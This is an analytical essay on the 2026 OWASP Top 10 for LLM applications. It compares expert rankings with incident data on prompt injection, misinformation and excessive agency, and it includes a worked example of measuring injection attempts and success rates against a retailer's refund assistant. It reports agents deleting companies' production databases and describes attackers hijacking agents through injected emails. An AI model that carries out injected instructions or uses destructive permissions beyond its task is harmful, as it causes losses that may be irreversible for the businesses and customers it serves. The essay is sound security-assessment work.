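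Labelling may explain more of the disagreement. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, describes how OWASP arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring holds amplifiers, such as excessive agency and insecure output handling. The centre holds the final impacts, which are sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

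The classifier gave each record one label. If it tended to label attacks by their result, the central risks should rank high and the entry points low. The three known ranks fit this prediction, with disclosure and misinformation near the top and prompt injection twelfth, but three is too few to test it well.

Studies that allow several labels per record give this explanation some support. Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in 18 of 100 software advisories and sensitive information disclosure in 17. The correction for classifier errors can't recover the missing injections, because the reviewer who made the answer key also gave each record only one label. But Lambros and Wilson published the text of 6,142 records, so somebody could read a sample of those labelled as disclosures and count how many of the disclosures began with hostile text.

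The databases' admission rules could also keep out prompt injection, since the CVE Program discourages entries for bypassing imperfect defences. If these rules are the main cause, most of the prompt injections that are listed should also involve an ordinary coding mistake. Shifat and colleagues' sample roughly fits this prediction, as ten of its 18 advisories on prompt injection also involved insecure output handling.

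If this explanation is right, prompt injection should also be more common in databases that accept reports of harmful behaviour even when there is no software flaw. But only two of the 257 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and July 2026 closely matched prompt injection. These databases depend on news reports, though, and companies have little reason to announce losses from prompt injection.

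Attacks may also be rare. Criminals have easier options, such as cloning a relative's voice or exploiting ordinary software flaws like Langflow's. EchoLeak has no known victims. If attacks are rare, even poorly defended applications should receive few of them. A low number today would still be weak evidence about next year, because criminals might switch methods once more companies let models move money.

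The incident record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Tests of how often attacks succeed aren't enough on their own either, because an attack that works half the time causes no damage if nobody tries it. Telling the explanations apart requires measuring both how often attackers try an attack and how often it works, which a company can do for its own application.

Suppose the refund assistant received a million emails last year. The retailer reads a random 10,000 of them and finds five real injection attempts, which suggests about 500 in the whole year. It then sends 1,000 similar attacks to a test copy of the assistant, and 30 trigger a refund. At that 3% success rate, about 15 of the year's attacks succeeded. The retailer repeats the test with the assistant's filters and permission checks turned off, and 400 of the 1,000 attacks work. At that 40% rate, about 200 of the year's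 attacks would have succeeded without defences. The defence effect is the difference, about 185 attacks.

If the retailer had found no attempts in the 10,000 emails, the true total for the year would probably be below 300. The retailer would learn more about its own risk from either result than from prompt injection's rank in a public database.

On the evidence so far, labelling and admission rules seem to explain most of the gap better than the defence effect does, because both directly affect vulnerability records. The defence effect may well be real, but OWASP treats it as established although nobody has measured it.

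Another problem is that Lambros and Wilson explain every gap in a way that leaves the experts' view intact. They attribute the low count for prompt injection to defences, the low counts for memory poisoning and MCP to newness, and the high counts for misinformation and weaponized abuse partly to broad definitions. Each explanation could be correct, but to test the experts' view, OWASP would have to state in advance what incident data would count against it.

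### Do practitioners underrate misinformation?

In a passage quoted by Invicti, OWASP's leads say that wrong answers turn into wrong actions more often in the incident record than voters assume. Invicti adds that many teams still judge the risk by how people used chatbots in the past. On this view, voters think of a customer who reads a wrong returns policy but overlook an agent that pays 400 refunds because of one.

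The argument about agents is sound, but Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high rank to deepfakes and disinformation, not to agents. A fake video of a politician isn't evidence that coding assistants file false bug reports or that refund agents misread dates, and it doesn't fit the misinformation entry well either.

Lambros and Wilson suggest that voters who ranked misinformation thirteenth may have excluded such cases, noting that many of the incidents involve harm produced by an AI system rather than a weakness inside an LLM. They also warn that the 99% figure is the model's probability that voters and records differ, and doesn't measure how far voters underrate the risk. The Invicti article omits that warning and says a rise of two places is "probably still conservative".

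The method could also have exaggerated the rank in other ways, especially through the assumed 1% recall, so second place is weak evidence that voters were wrong.

Better evidence comes from cases that clearly involve a language model's mistakes, such as the invented citations in Charlotin's database and the errors in formal records in the AI Incident Database. These cases show that wrong answers regularly cause trouble, though such cases are unusually easy to find. A ranking by frequency should probably place misinformation higher than thirteenth, but a ranking by what a security team can prevent could leave it there, because most of these errors involved no attacker.

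### Excessive agency and the cost of restricting it

Several accounts of the 2026 list, including one by Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity in OWASP's announcement, name excessive agency as the risk on which voters and the incident record agree most clearly. Invicti makes the same claim, but its summary of the list calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry where the two fully agree. Lambros and Wilson also name disclosure as the risk that ranks near the top of both. They don't include excessive agency among the five largest disagreements, but they don't mention it as a point of agreement either.

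Evidence independent of that claim supports moving excessive agency up. Shifat and colleagues found it in 20 of their 100 advisories, more than any category except supply chain, and agents have reportedly deleted several companies' production databases. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that agents with memory, tool access and file permissions had become normal by 2026. The model supports a move from sixth into the middle tier, but not specifically to third place.

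Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the high ranking. He argues that a system can find and repair its own security gaps only if it has enough agency to change itself, so restricting that agency makes software less capable and less secure. He also doubts that more approval steps will help. Reviewers can inspect ordinary software before release, but an agent produces new behaviour every time it runs, so they can't approve that behaviour in advance. He would put the effort into detecting failures quickly, finding their cause and letting the system adapt.

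He is right that an agent used for defence needs permission to act. Suppose the retailer runs a second agent that watches for refund fraud. If it can only write reports, a fraud ring that starts at midnight can collect refunds until a clerk arrives at nine. If the agent can suspend refunds, it can stop the losses within minutes.

However, OWASP's entry concerns systems with more power than their task needs. A fraud monitor needs to be able to suspend refunds, but not to delete customer accounts or edit the warehouse log. The retailer can also choose permissions by how easily it can reverse a mistake. Fast feedback helps with a wrongly suspended refund, which makes an honest customer wait a day, but it comes too late for a deleted order database, which may be lost permanently.

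Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth answers the point about unpredictable behaviour by arguing that a company can limit what a model's login allows even if it can't predict what the model will do. If the fraud monitor's login can read only one order at a time, an attacker who takes control of the monitor can't copy the whole customer database in one request.

The hard cases are agents whose task requires dangerous permissions. An agent that repairs a production database must be able to change it, and the same access would let it destroy the data. The company can keep backups that the agent can't reach and have a separate program check each repair, but it can't remove the permission without giving up the repairs. Maccherone has identified a real trade-off for these agents, although he offers no evidence that systems with more freedom suffer fewer losses.
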